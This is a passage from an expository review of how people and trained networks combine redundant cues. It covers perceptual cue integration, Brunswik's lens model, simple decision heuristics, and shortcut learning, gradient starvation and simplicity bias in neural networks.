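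The brain also seems to keep the separate estimates. Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, scanned people as they located lights and sounds. Activity in visual and auditory areas matched estimates that assume separate sources, and activity in one part of the parietal cortex matched an estimate that assumes a single source. Activity reflected uncertainty about the number of sources only further along the cortical hierarchy, in a neighbouring part of the parietal cortex. An observer that stored only the combined estimate would have no separate estimates to use after deciding that the signals came from different sources.

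### The dispute over optimal combination

Landy and colleagues cite many studies, including studies of slant, size, shape and location, in which people's weights and thresholds came close to the predictions. But Rahnev and Denison's 2018 review of suboptimal perception collects numerous studies that did not find the expected benefit from a second cue. *Texture and haptic cues in slant discrimination* (2005) reports an intermediate case in which people gave more weight to more reliable cues but were less precise than the best weights would allow.

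Even the standard example, combining sight and hearing, is less well supported than its fame suggests. Negen and colleagues list five other studies of similar tasks that did not find a benefit from combining the cues. They also note that Alais and Burr's study had only six observers, not all of them new to the task. Alais and Burr's result is clear in the group average but weak for individuals. They count two of the six observers as significantly better with both cues than with the better single cue, but only one of the six p-values they list is below 0.05.

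It is hard to tell from a small experiment how people combine cues, because different strategies predict nearly the same results. Scarfe argued in 2022 that many published experiments cannot distinguish weighted averaging from simpler alternatives. One alternative is to use a single cue on each trial and switch cues between trials. An observer who relies on vision in 80% of trials and touch in the other 20% gives the same average answer as one who always weights them 0.8 and 0.2, so the measured weights are identical.

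The thresholds should differ, but sometimes not by much. For the two distance cues in the previous section, with variances of 1 and 4, the typical error is 0.89 with the best weights, 1 with the better cue alone, and 1.26 with switching. An experiment could rule out switching fairly easily but would need precise measurements to tell averaging from using only the better cue. Jones compares fourteen ways of making a decision from several cues and also finds that quite different methods often predict similar sensitivity. The most informative test uses equally noisy cues, as Alais and Burr did for their main comparison, because averaging then lowers the typical error from 1 to 0.71.

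The single-cue thresholds are also open to question. Todd, Christensen and Guckes (2010), in *Are discrimination thresholds a valid measure of variance for judgments of slant*, doubt that these thresholds measure the noise in a cue. Even if they do, they may also include noise from the observer's decision. If decision noise adds 1 to each variance in the example, the experimenter measures variances of 2 and 5 and predicts weights of 0.71 and 0.29, although the best weights are still 0.8 and 0.2. Landy and colleagues report that two studies of slant checked for decision noise and found it negligible.

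### A theory without reliability weights

Fulvio Domini raises a more fundamental objection. His Intrinsic Constraint theory does not use weighted averages of this kind. *Perceiving depth from texture and disparity cues* (2023) rejects three assumptions of the standard account: that each depth cue gives an estimate of the true shape, that the visual system knows how uncertain each estimate is, and that it combines them to make the result as precise as possible. In the paper's first experiment, people's judgements of depth did not match the true shape, which contradicts the first assumption.

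The two theories predict different effects of adding a cue. Under weighted averaging, two cues that both indicate a slant of 30° give an estimate of 30°, whatever their weights. Under Intrinsic Constraint theory, more cues make a surface look more slanted. *Perceived Surface Slant Is Systematically Biased in the Actively-Generated Optic Flow* (2012) reports that when people judged a surface from the way its image changed as they moved their heads, it looked 14% more slanted if they also viewed it with both eyes. But the paper notes that the larger value was also closer to the true slant, so the extra cue may simply have made perception more accurate.

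The theory could also explain how a second cue lowers thresholds without reducing noise. If the second cue stretches perceived depth, it also stretches the difference between two depths, which makes them easier to tell apart. So a lower threshold with two cues is weaker evidence for reliability weighting than it first seems.

Landy and colleagues explain the extra depth differently. In one older experiment, people underestimated depth from texture alone and from shading alone but judged it about correctly when they had both, as if the two depths had been added. The surfaces were shown on a flat screen, so sharpness and focus were cues to flatness. In their account, adding a second depth cue reduces the weight of these flatness cues, so perceived depth increases. This plausibly explains part of the effect but cannot easily account for a full sum. If texture and shading are equally reliable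 and each alone gives half the true depth, the two together should give only two thirds of it.

Buckley and Frisby found direct evidence that the flatness of a screen affects how people weigh depth cues. They compared ridges on a computer display with real ridges made of textured card on wooden forms. Texture had a large influence on perceived depth on the display but hardly any with the real ridges, where perceived depth followed the actual shape. When people looked through pinholes, which make everything about equally sharp, the results for the real ridges became similar to those for the display.

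*Weak overcomes strong in sensory integration* (Aubuchon, Kemp and colleagues, 2024) combined shading with the difference between the two eyes' views, which is supposed to be the most reliable depth cue at close range. Shading changed the shape that people saw in all three experiments. Neither the measured reliability of shading nor rejection of the other cue could explain this. If a cue can have more influence than its reliability warrants, we cannot always tell which cue people follow by measuring how noisy each one is.

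Some recent findings are harder to assign to either side. In *Depth perception changes following adaptation to cue-dependent invariants* (2025), the weight people gave to the two eyes' views depended on how steeply the surface leaned, the direction in which it leaned, and whether the cues disagreed about steepness, direction or both. Under reliability weighting, weights can change with slant because the noise in each cue changes too. Hillis, Watt and colleagues (2004) tested that kind of prediction in *Slant from texture and disparity cues*. But a difference in weights supports reliability weighting only if separate measurements of the noise show a corresponding change.

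Scarfe, Horwood and Riddell (2026), in *Testing models of sensory cue integration with physiological measurements*, measure eye responses to try to avoid the problems with thresholds. When we look at something closer, the eyes turn inward and refocus. In an existing set of recordings, they found that responses to each distance cue alone predicted responses to targets with several cues well, more clearly for the turning of the eyes than for focusing. This is evidence that some simple rule for combining cues holds before any conscious decision, but it doesn't settle whether perception follows the same rule.

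Landy and colleagues defend optimality as a starting assumption. They argue that evolution and learning should make people good at tasks that matter, and that when people seem to fall short, the experimenter has often misunderstood the task. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a researcher can nearly always explain a failure by proposing another hidden cue or expectation. Such an explanation is convincing when an independent test confirms the hidden cue, as the pinhole test did.

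### Senses that are out of line

Negen and colleagues offer an explanation for some of the failures that is consistent with the standard account. Combining cues helps only if they agree on average, and a person's senses may be slightly misaligned. The researchers measured this misalignment in 95 children aged 7 to 10, an age at which most studies find no benefit from combining cues. The children judged slant from texture and from the two eyes' views. Those with larger misalignments benefited less from having both cues, and the half with the smallest misalignments did combine them.

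In a second experiment, adults located lights and sounds before and after training designed to align the two senses. They combined the cues more after the training. Negen and colleagues call the evidence strong but preliminary. The children's result is a correlation, so a third factor, such as general maturity of the visual system, might explain some of it.

Alais and Burr (2019) take a similar view of development. They argue that the senses must calibrate each other before they can be usefully combined, and that the standard model describes human performance very well after that. The five failed studies of adults are hard to reconcile with this view, unless many adults are also poorly calibrated in the laboratory. This is possible, because auditory biases differ between people and settings.

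A misalignment could have this effect through causal inference. An observer whose hearing and sight constantly disagree may conclude that the signals come from different sources. But with the values Körding and colleagues fitted, a 5° gap lowers the probability of a single source only from 39% to 36%, because hearing is too noisy for a small gap to be strong evidence of separate sources. The misalignment would need to be larger, or the cues more precise, for this inference to stop people from combining the cues.

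### What people do with a misleading cue

People adjust quickly to noise, but they handle a biased cue well only when it is far enough from the others to be noticed. The two tables above suggest that moderate conflicts do the most harm. A misleading outline shifts the perceived slant by 4.4° when it is 15° off but by only 1° when it is 25° off. The light shifts the perceived location of the sound most when the two are 10° apart, out of the four separations shown. People give a slightly wrong cue a large weight, but its error is small, and they give a very wrong cue little weight.

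A conflict between only two cues does not show which one is wrong. Landy and colleagues imagine someone whose new glasses make a level surface look slanted by 20°. The surface still feels level, so if sight and touch are equally reliable, it seems slanted by 10° when the person uses both. Averaging the cues halves the visual error but makes the judgement less accurate than touch alone.

Photographs show how people cope when many cues fail together. Texture, shading and perspective all indicate a scene with depth, although the paper is flat. Fewer cues, such as the two eyes' views and the focus of the eyes, indicate the flat surface, but people still don't mistake a poster of a corridor for a real one. Knill describes how we see both the scene in the picture and the surface of the page, and turn our hands to match the page if asked to grasp it. People manage this partly because the cues that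 remain accurate depend on different facts about the world, and partly because they know what a picture is.

This kind of knowledge doesn't help with the ventriloquist effect. A ventriloquist moves a puppet's mouth in time with the words, which is strong evidence that the voice and the mouth have a single source. The causal-inference model represents this as a higher p_common. If p_common rises from 0.28 to 0.9, an observer who sees the mouth 10° to the side of where they hear the voice will place the voice 8.3° towards the mouth instead of 2.5°. Neither the sight of the puppet nor the sound of the voice is unusually noisy, and outside the theatre it is sensible to assume that a voice belongs to the mouth that moves with it. The ventriloquist exploits this assumption, so the audience hears the voice coming from the puppet even though they know it can't speak.

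## Ecological validity and cues whose meaning changes

When we see a mouth moving and hear a voice, the voice almost always comes from that mouth. A ventriloquist's act is an exception that exploits this relation. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked in Vienna and later at Berkeley, built a theory of perception around such relations.

In Brunswik's *lens model*, a property that the observer can't sense directly, such as the size of a distant tree, produces many cues. The observer combines them into one judgement, much as a lens focuses scattered rays to a point. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the analogy to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. A cue's *ecological validity* is its correlation with the property in a given environment, and its *cue utilisation* is its correlation with the observer's judgements. *Achievement* is the correlation between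 the judgements and the property. In an early application outside perception, ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of an inkblot test, and their median achievement was 0.47.

A cue's ecological validity depends on the environment. In a European shop, a yellow skin is a good sign that a banana is ripe. In tropical heat, some bananas ripen while still green, so colour is a worse guide there, even when the buyer sees it clearly.

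Many psychologists now use "ecological validity" to mean that an experiment resembles everyday life. Brunswik's students objected because he had used the term for a property of cues. He had a separate term, *representative design*, for experiments that reflect the conditions people live in.

### Cues that stand in for one another

When clouds hide the sun, pigeons can navigate by the earth's magnetic field. Brunswik called this kind of substitution *vicarious functioning*. Adelman, Dhami and Kaufmann (2025), in *Vicarious Mediation and Vicarious Functioning*, distinguish it from *vicarious mediation*, the substitutes the environment offers, whether or not anyone uses them. Their distinction is close to the one between redundant use and redundant inputs. They point out that if two valid cues are perfectly correlated, a person needs only one, and people who rely on different ones do equally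 well. The choice matters once the environment changes and the cues are no longer perfectly correlated.

Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, describes a survey of how one student judged sizes in everyday life. An assistant repeatedly stopped her during her day, asked for the size of whatever she was looking at, then measured it. Her 93 estimates had a correlation of about 0.99 with the true sizes, with both on a logarithmic scale. For the 59 objects larger than 10 cm, her estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true sizes, although the size of the image in her eye had a correlation of only 0.14. She must have used other information, such as cues to distance, and she may also have known roughly how big familiar objects are. The correlations make her look more accurate than she was. The largest object was about 100,000 times the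 size of the smallest, so the correlation stayed high even though a few estimates were wrong by a factor of three or more.

The survey is an example of representative design, in which the researcher samples situations from the environment of interest, much as psychologists usually sample people, and leaves the natural correlations among cues intact. A conventional experiment that varies one cue and holds the rest fixed removes the redundancy that allows one cue to substitute for another.

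Brunswik complained that psychologists tested many people on very few objects. In one study of whether people can judge intelligence from photographs, 63 judges saw only 12 faces. Another study used 20 photographs and reported a correlation of 0.51 between intelligence and the pooled judgements. Brunswik's own study used 46 and found correlations between zero and 0.1. More judges can't make up for too few faces, just as more photographs from the same ten wildlife cameras would not show how well a classifier works at an eleventh site.

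### Measuring validity in natural scenes

Measuring a cue's validity requires a sample of scenes but no observers. People tend to see lines that are close together as parts of one thing, and Gestalt psychologists attributed this to how the brain organises what it sees. Brunswik and Kamiya (1953), in *Ecological cue-validity of proximity and of other Gestalt factors*, tested whether closeness is also good evidence that two lines belong together. They measured the gaps between 892 pairs of neighbouring, roughly parallel lines in seven stills from a popular film, and noted whether both lines were edges of the same fully visible object. The correlation between closeness and belonging to the same object was 0.12, or 0.34 when they compared objects only with the empty spaces between objects.

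The relation reversed when objects were compared only with shadows, giving a correlation of −0.22, because the lines around a shadow were typically 0.7 mm apart in the pictures and the two edges of an object were 1.2 mm apart. Brunswik suspected that this was because the strong film lighting cast narrow shadows along the edges of objects. Even the correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variance, so closeness is a weak cue. He also noted that the cue's validity shows only that people could have learned this grouping rule from experience, not that they did.

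His student Stanford Seidner measured cues to depth in 30 photographs of scenes from one person's daily routine. He correlated the true distances of 20 random points in each scene with their position in the picture and their brightness. The correlations depended heavily on whether he included points in the sky, which he treated as lying at a fixed, large distance.

| Sign of greater distance | Validity with sky | Validity without sky |
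|---|---|---|
| Higher in the picture | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Brighter | 0.39 | −0.06 |

The sky is bright and far away, which seems to be the main reason brightness predicted distance. Someone who learned to judge distance by brightness outdoors would probably find it useless in a corridor.

### What a change of environment does to a judge

Seidner's figures can illustrate the *lens model equation*, which Ledyard Tucker put into its usual form in 1964. It divides achievement, r_a, into parts that depend on the environment, the judge and the match between them:

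r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

R_e is the correlation between the property and the best linear prediction of it from the cues, so it measures how predictable the environment is. R_s is the correlation between the judgements and the best linear prediction of them from the same cues, so it measures how consistently the judge follows a linear rule. G is the correlation between those two predictions and measures how well the judge's weights suit the environment. C is the correlation between the errors of the two predictions. It is zero if the judge gains nothing from other cues or from using these cues nonlinearly.

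Suppose someone judges distance by giving equal weight to height in the picture and brightness, with R_s = 0.9 and C = 0. For simplicity, assume the two cues are uncorrelated, although points in the sky are usually both high and bright. With the sky included, R_e = √(0.41² + 0.39²) = 0.57. Equal weights are almost ideal here, so G is 1.00 and achievement is 1.00 × 0.57 × 0.9 = 0.51. Without the sky, R_e falls to 0.22 and G to 0.49, which lowers achievement to 0.10.

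The judge is as consistent as before, since R_s has not changed. Learning the best weights for the new environment would bring G back to 1 but raise achievement only to 0.20, because reweighting can't restore information that the cues no longer carry.

An equally consistent judge who used only height would have an achievement of 0.37 with the sky and 0.19 without it. One who used only brightness would have 0.35 and −0.05. Using both cues is best in the familiar environment. In the new one, it is worse than using height alone but better than using brightness alone, so it protects the judge against picking the wrong cue.

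### Learning new cues and losing them

Training can make an arbitrary signal affect what people see, an effect psychologists call *cue recruitment*. Haijiang, Saunders, Stone and Backus demonstrated it in 2006 with a rotating wireframe cube, which can appear to turn either way when there are no depth cues. During training, depth cues fixed the direction, and a signal such as the cube's position on the screen always matched it. When the researchers removed the depth cues, people tended to see the direction that had been paired with that position. The cube's movement across the screen also became a cue, but a weaker one, and a sound did not become a cue.

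Jain, Fuller and Backus (2010), in *Absence of Cue-Recruitment for Extrinsic Signals*, tested whether a signal has to belong to the object to affect how people see it. They paired the cube's rotation with mechanical sounds, with a disc beside the cube, or with a ring of swirling dots around it. None of these signals affected what people saw after a 480-trial session, or what three of the participants saw after ten days of training. The researchers argue that learning every possible association, such as one between depth and the temperature of a person's big toe, would be inefficient because many correlations are accidental.

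Jain, Fuller and Backus (2014), in *Cue-Recruitment for Extrinsic Signals after Training with Low Information Stimuli*, weakened the depth cues during training. People then learned to use the swirling dots weakly, but still did not learn to use a sound. These experiments were small, with six to eight people in each of the 2010 single-session tests. They suggest that people are partly protected from accidental correlations because some signals are hard for them to learn to use, whereas the networks that learned to recognise digits from one added pixel had no such protection.

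A newly learned cue can also lose its effect quickly. In a 1936 experiment by Kai von Fieandt, people saw a light grey disc in a shadow whose edge was hidden, so the disc looked dark. When the edge came into view, the disc looked lighter. After many repetitions, a small visible tip of the shadow was enough to make the disc look lighter, but this effect weakened soon after training ended.

Even a cue that remains valid may lose its effect. In an experiment by Brunswik and Herma, 36 people lifted pairs of weights, and heavy weights appeared on one side two thirds of the time. People came to expect this without being told. When the two weights were equal, the one on the usually heavy side felt lighter by contrast. This illusion peaked at the eleventh trial and then declined, although the pattern continued. Brunswik could not tell whether people's expectations had weakened or the illusion had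 stopped being a good measure of them.

Experience can also change the weights of familiar cues. Ernst, Banks and Bülthoff showed in 2000 that after touch had agreed with one of two conflicting visual cues to slant, people gave that cue more weight when judging slant by sight alone. *Newly learned shape–color associations show signatures of reliability-weighted averaging without forced fusion* reports that people weighted newly learned and familiar cues roughly by reliability when combining them, without losing access to either one. Such relearning depends on feedback or on other cues that are still reliable.

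### Equal weights and single cues

Brunswik thought that a well-adapted observer should use many cues and give the most weight to the most valid ones. Research on judgement has tested how much these weights matter. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared regression, which fits the weights to past cases, with equal weighting, which puts all the predictors on the same scale and adds them up. The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes.

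| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better in the two smaller samples and worse in the largest. Dawes lists the grades twice because two groups of judges predicted them for the same students, so the evidence for equal weights looks broader than it is. Regression had scored 0.69 for grades and 0.54 for faculty ratings on the cases used to fit it, so some of its apparent accuracy came from fitting chance patterns in those cases. Dawes says regression needs 15 to 20 cases per predictor to beat equal weights.

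A rough calculation shows why. Suppose there are p uncorrelated predictors, each with variance 1, and regression estimates their weights from n cases. Errors in those estimates add about pσ²/n to its squared error on new cases, where σ² is the variance that the predictors can't explain. If we use equal weights and estimate only their common size, estimation adds just σ²/n. But the true weights β_i differ from their mean β̄, and ignoring those differences adds Σ(β_i − β̄)². Equal weights therefore predict new cases better when

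Σ(β_i − β̄)² < (p − 1)σ²/n.

If a target with variance 1 has ten predictors, five with a true weight of 0.2 and five with 0.1, the left side is 0.025 and σ² is 0.75. Equal weights then do better than regression up to about 270 cases. If the true weights are 0.25 and 0.05, regression does better beyond about 60 cases.

Equal weights work better when cues are redundant, because different weightings of correlated cues give similar answers. Dawes notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two sums rises to 0.93. Redundancy also makes the separate weights harder to estimate, so regression risks more error for a smaller possible gain over equal weights.

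A simpler rule, *take-the-best*, relies on one cue at a time. To decide which of two cities is larger, it starts with the most valid cue, such as whether a city is the national capital. If only one city is, the rule picks that city without using the other cues. Otherwise it moves on to the next cue.

In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared these methods across 20 environments, with targets ranging from school dropout rates to fish fertility. They fitted each method to half of the objects and tested it on the other half.

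| Method | Correct on the fitted half | Correct on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 77% | 68% |
| Equal weights | 73% | 69% |
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% |

Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, argue that ignoring information can make inferences from limited data more accurate. A simple rule makes some systematic errors but is less sensitive to random variation in the sample.

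A single cue can also be enough because the others can't change the decision. If four yes-or-no cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three together can't outweigh the first, so take-the-best always agrees with the weighted sum. Şimşek examined 51 natural environments in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* and found that this structure was common, as were cases in which one option was at least as good as the other on every cue, where any positive weights lead to the same choice. Simple rules could therefore match a linear rule and occasionally beat it.

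These comparisons do not show that fitted weights are a bad idea. Ordinary regression is a weak baseline when data are scarce, and methods that shrink the weights towards zero or towards each other would probably have narrowed the gap. Czerlinski and colleagues also split numerical cues at the median, which discarded information that regression could have used. Using equal weights requires someone to choose the predictors and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes credits human experts with this skill, but nobody can do it by hand for the thousands of features in an image.

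The main limitation for robustness is that the new cases came from the same environments as the old ones, so the results only measure error in familiar conditions. Take-the-best did best on the 20 environments, but it would be the most exposed if the best cue reversed its meaning in a new environment. When that cue separated the options, take-the-best would almost always choose the wrong one. Equal weighting would be misled by only one of several cues, unless the others failed too.

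### Changed validity and spurious features

In Brunswik's terms, a spurious feature is roughly a cue whose ecological validity varies between environments, and a model's reliance on it is cue utilisation. In the toy problem with cows and camels, the background nearly always matches the class in training. If, in a new environment, the classes are equally common and the background matches only half the time, its validity there is zero. The trained model still uses the background as before, so G falls while R_s stays about the same.

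The correspondence isn't exact, because a correlation also depends on how much the cue varies. Suppose the target equals the cue plus noise with a variance of 1. If the cue's variance is 1, the correlation is 0.71. In an environment where the cue's variance is only 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.45, but the rule for predicting the target stays the same. The cue is invariant despite its lower validity, and a model that has learned the rule needs no correction. The rule can also change while the correlation stays the same. If the target becomes twice the cue plus noise twice as large, the old rule's predictions are half as large as they should be.

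Validity also describes each cue separately. Under Moayeri and colleagues' definition, a cue that only repeats information already in the core features can be spurious and still have high validity in every environment. We can't identify such a cue from its correlation with the target alone.

Brunswik thought that no cue was foolproof and that observers should rely on cues according to their validity in their own environment. By that standard, a classifier trained on pastures is right to use grass as a cue. But unlike a person who moves to the coast, a model with fixed weights can't learn from feedback that grass no longer helps.

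Representative design could reveal the problem before anyone uses the model, but only if the researcher knows which environment to sample, and nobody knows that for an unforeseen shift. *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* shows that sampling different populations of situations can lead to different conclusions.

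## Whether trained networks use all the cues available

When a shift leaves several cues intact, those cues help a model only if its output depends on them. Researchers can tell which cues take-the-best or equal weights uses by reading the rule, but a neural network learns which cues to use during training, so they have to run experiments to find out.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images of simple shapes on a black background, in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. A network could reach 100% accuracy by using any one of these cues or any mixture of them. The test images contained every combination of the four, so the cues often indicated different classes. For each cue, the researchers counted how often the network's answer matched the class that cue indicated. With three classes,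 a cue that had no influence would match a third of the time.

After training, a plain feedforward network and a vision transformer gave answers that matched colour nearly 100% of the time, and size, shape and orientation about 33% of the time each. ResNet20, a convolutional network, also relied mainly on colour, but size, shape and orientation had some influence, in decreasing order. Ten training runs from different random starting weights gave similar results.

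The 33% figures follow from the first figure, because answers that always match colour can match the other cues only by chance. A better comparison is a network that gives each cue one vote and breaks ties at random, which would match each cue about 59% of the time. The other three cues all agree against colour in 6 of the 81 combinations, so colour would score at most 93% if they could outvote it. In two of the three architectures, colour seems to have outweighed the other cues even when they all agreed.

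The networks could have learned the other cues. When the researchers stopped colour from predicting the label, the networks relied on size instead. The researchers also tested photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age each predicted the label. Ethnicity had the most influence in all three architectures, but it did not dominate as colour had. None of the three cues could account for the networks' perfect accuracy on familiar combinations, so the networks were probably also using a cue that nobody had labelled.

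Many settings of a network's weights classify the training images perfectly. Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks favour the simplest cue because most of these settings use it. To test this, they took networks that each relied on one cue, disturbed their weights and trained them again. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while those that had relied on another cue increasingly switched to colour as the disturbance grew.

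They also measured the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn each cue. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. In theory, the probability that random weights produce a function f has an upper limit that falls exponentially with the function's complexity K(f), roughly p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b), where a and b are constants. The order of the parameter counts matches the order of influence in ResNet20. This match is modest evidence because it covers only four cues, and "simple" here may mean little more than "easy for this kind of network to fit". The disturbance test also ranked shape ahead of size, which does not match the parameter counts.

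### Why one cue can supply most of the output

Even a linear model with two cues behaves like this. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and both cues predict it perfectly, but the first has three times the scale, so that x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y. The model's output is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent reduces the squared error ½(y − f)² by repeatedly changing each weight a little:

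Δw₁ = η(y − f)x₁ and Δw₂ = η(y − f)x₂,

where η is the learning rate. Both weights respond to the same error, and x₁ is always three times x₂, so w₁ remains three times w₂ throughout training. The error reaches zero when 3w₁ + w₂ = 1, which gives w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The first cue then supplies 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the output, or 90%, and the second supplies 10%.

If a shift reverses the first cue, the output for a label of +1 becomes −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, and the model gives the wrong answer. If the shift reverses the second cue instead, the output is 0.8 and the answer is still right.

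Weights of 1/6 and 1/2 would fit the training data just as well and make the two cues contribute equally. But gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which favors the larger cue because it needs only a small weight to have a large effect.

With more cues, a cue of scale a_i supplies a share of a_i²/Σa_j². Enough weak cues can protect a linear model against the reversal of a strong one. A cue with three times the scale of the others counts as much as nine of them, so the model would survive its reversal if it had more than nine of the smaller cues. It would need more than 10,000 if the large cue had a hundred times the scale of the others, as the background signal does in the toy problem with cows and camels.

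The result changes if the larger cue is imperfect. Suppose it matches the label in 90% of training cases, while the smaller cue always does. The best fit uses only the smaller cue, and gradient descent eventually reaches it. But early in training, the larger cue's contribution rises to 0.66, while the smaller cue's is only 0.18. The smaller cue overtakes it after more than four times as much training, so a model whose training stopped early would rely more on the less reliable cue.

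Neural networks can also rely on the less predictive of two cues. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports experiments with two cues in which one was amplified. When both cues predicted the label equally well, networks relied on the amplified one. With a fourfold amplification, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. The effect was stronger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units.

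### Blocking and overshadowing

Psychologists had already found this kind of competition in animals. When a tone and a light come on together and food always follows, an animal usually learns less about each than it would have learned about either one alone. Psychologists call this *overshadowing*. In *blocking*, the animal first learns that the tone alone predicts food. When the experimenter then adds the light, the animal learns little about it, although the light now predicts food just as well as the tone does.

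In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that explains both effects:

ΔV_i = α_iβ(λ − ΣV_j).

V_i is the strength of the association between cue i and the outcome, α_i is the cue's salience, β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support. The sum covers all cues present on that trial, so the bracket is the part of the outcome that those cues together do not yet predict. Once the bracket reaches zero, no cue gains strength.

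As *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (2020) points out, the use of this total makes the rule effectively identical to one that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 for training simple artificial neurons. The linear model above shows why. For a label of +1, a cue of scale a_i contributes V_i = w_ia_i to the output. Multiplying the gradient step for w_i by a_i gives

ΔV_i = ηa_i²(y − ΣV_j),

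which is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a salience proportional to the square of the scale. The two-cue model is then a case of overshadowing in which one cue is nine times as salient as the other. Small differences matter less. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) represents a more salient cue by multiplying its input by 1.2, and in the linear rule this would give it 59% of the total.

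The rule also shows how strong blocking can be. If α_iβ is 0.3 for both cues, eight trials with the tone alone bring its strength to 1 − 0.7⁸, or 0.94. The tone and the light then share the remaining 0.06, so the light ends up with 0.03. Without those eight trials, the light would have reached 0.5.

*Attention as Conditioning* (2025) applies the same test to linear transformers, a simplified relative of the networks behind today's language models. Linear transformers keep a memory that changes with each new input. Blocking appears exactly as the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts when the memory changes in proportion to the remaining error, but does not appear at all when it follows a Hebbian rule, which strengthens an association whenever a cue and an outcome occur together. Blocking therefore depends on the shared error, but scale would matter even without it. In the two-cue model, Hebbian weights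 would also grow in proportion to each cue's scale, and the larger cue would still supply 90% of the output.

The similarity between these equations does not show that animals learn by gradient descent. *PALMS* (2026), which describes software for simulating models of animal learning, notes that psychologists have interpreted blocking in several ways. In one of the two models it compares, the attention given to each cue also changes with experience.

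### Gradient starvation

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy instead of squared error. With labels y = ±1 and model output f, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−yf)), and the size of its gradient with respect to f is the probability the model gives to the wrong class. If one cue is enough to make yf = 5, that probability is 0.7%, so the example contributes almost nothing to learning other cues.

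*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this effect. The researchers brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats, trained a network on them and tested it on unaltered photographs. Learning to use brightness had hindered the network from learning the other features.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j. Formally, dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0, where s_i is the strength of feature i and z_j* is the response to feature j after training. For a simplified network whose output is linear in its parameters, they proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples. In a small experiment, they also trained an ordinary network to separate two curved groups of points.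 The network used both coordinates when the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, but only the horizontal coordinate when the groups were just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them. Longer training, dropout and a penalty on large weights did not make the network use the vertical coordinate again.

Pezeshki and colleagues used coloured digits to show that learning a second cue can improve accuracy under distribution shift. Networks had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 85% of training images but only 10% of test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test. Another network, trained with a penalty on large outputs to keep it from becoming too confident, scored 68.4%.

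Both networks had learned colour, since both scored 9.4% on blank images that contained only the reversed colour. The second network had also learned shape, and shape usually outweighed colour when they conflicted. This lowered its accuracy on the training images to 70%, where colour alone would have given 85%. When two cues conflict, a network has to follow one of them, and the training data favoured colour, the cue that was later reversed. The researchers also used the test conditions to choose the strength of the penalty, which nobody could do for an unforeseen shift.

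### Simplicity bias

A cue can also dominate because it is simple. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. Their simplest cue was a number, positive for one class and negative for the other, so one threshold separates them. In their complex cues, the two classes alternated in five bands, which take four thresholds to separate.

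One dataset had a single simple cue and 249 complex ones, each perfectly predictive of the label. Scrambling all 249 complex cues didn't reduce the network's accuracy, but scrambling only the simple one reduced it to chance. Networks trained without the simple cue learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough capacity and examples to learn them.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple cue noisy, so that it could give only 95% accuracy, while the complex cues could still give 100%. The networks still relied on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new examples from the same source, so the extra cues did not reduce error even without a distribution shift.

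The same pattern appeared with images that placed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and scrambling the vehicles did not change their accuracy, even though a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4%.

These datasets are artificial and make one cue much simpler than the rest. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for images in which texture distinguishes the classes. The many fine details together predicted the class better than the few coarse patterns did, but the networks learned from the coarse patterns. They learned from the fine details only when the coarse patterns were missing from the training images. These images are closer to the case the redundancy claim is about, in which many cues are useful mainly in combination, but the networks left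 most of those cues unused.

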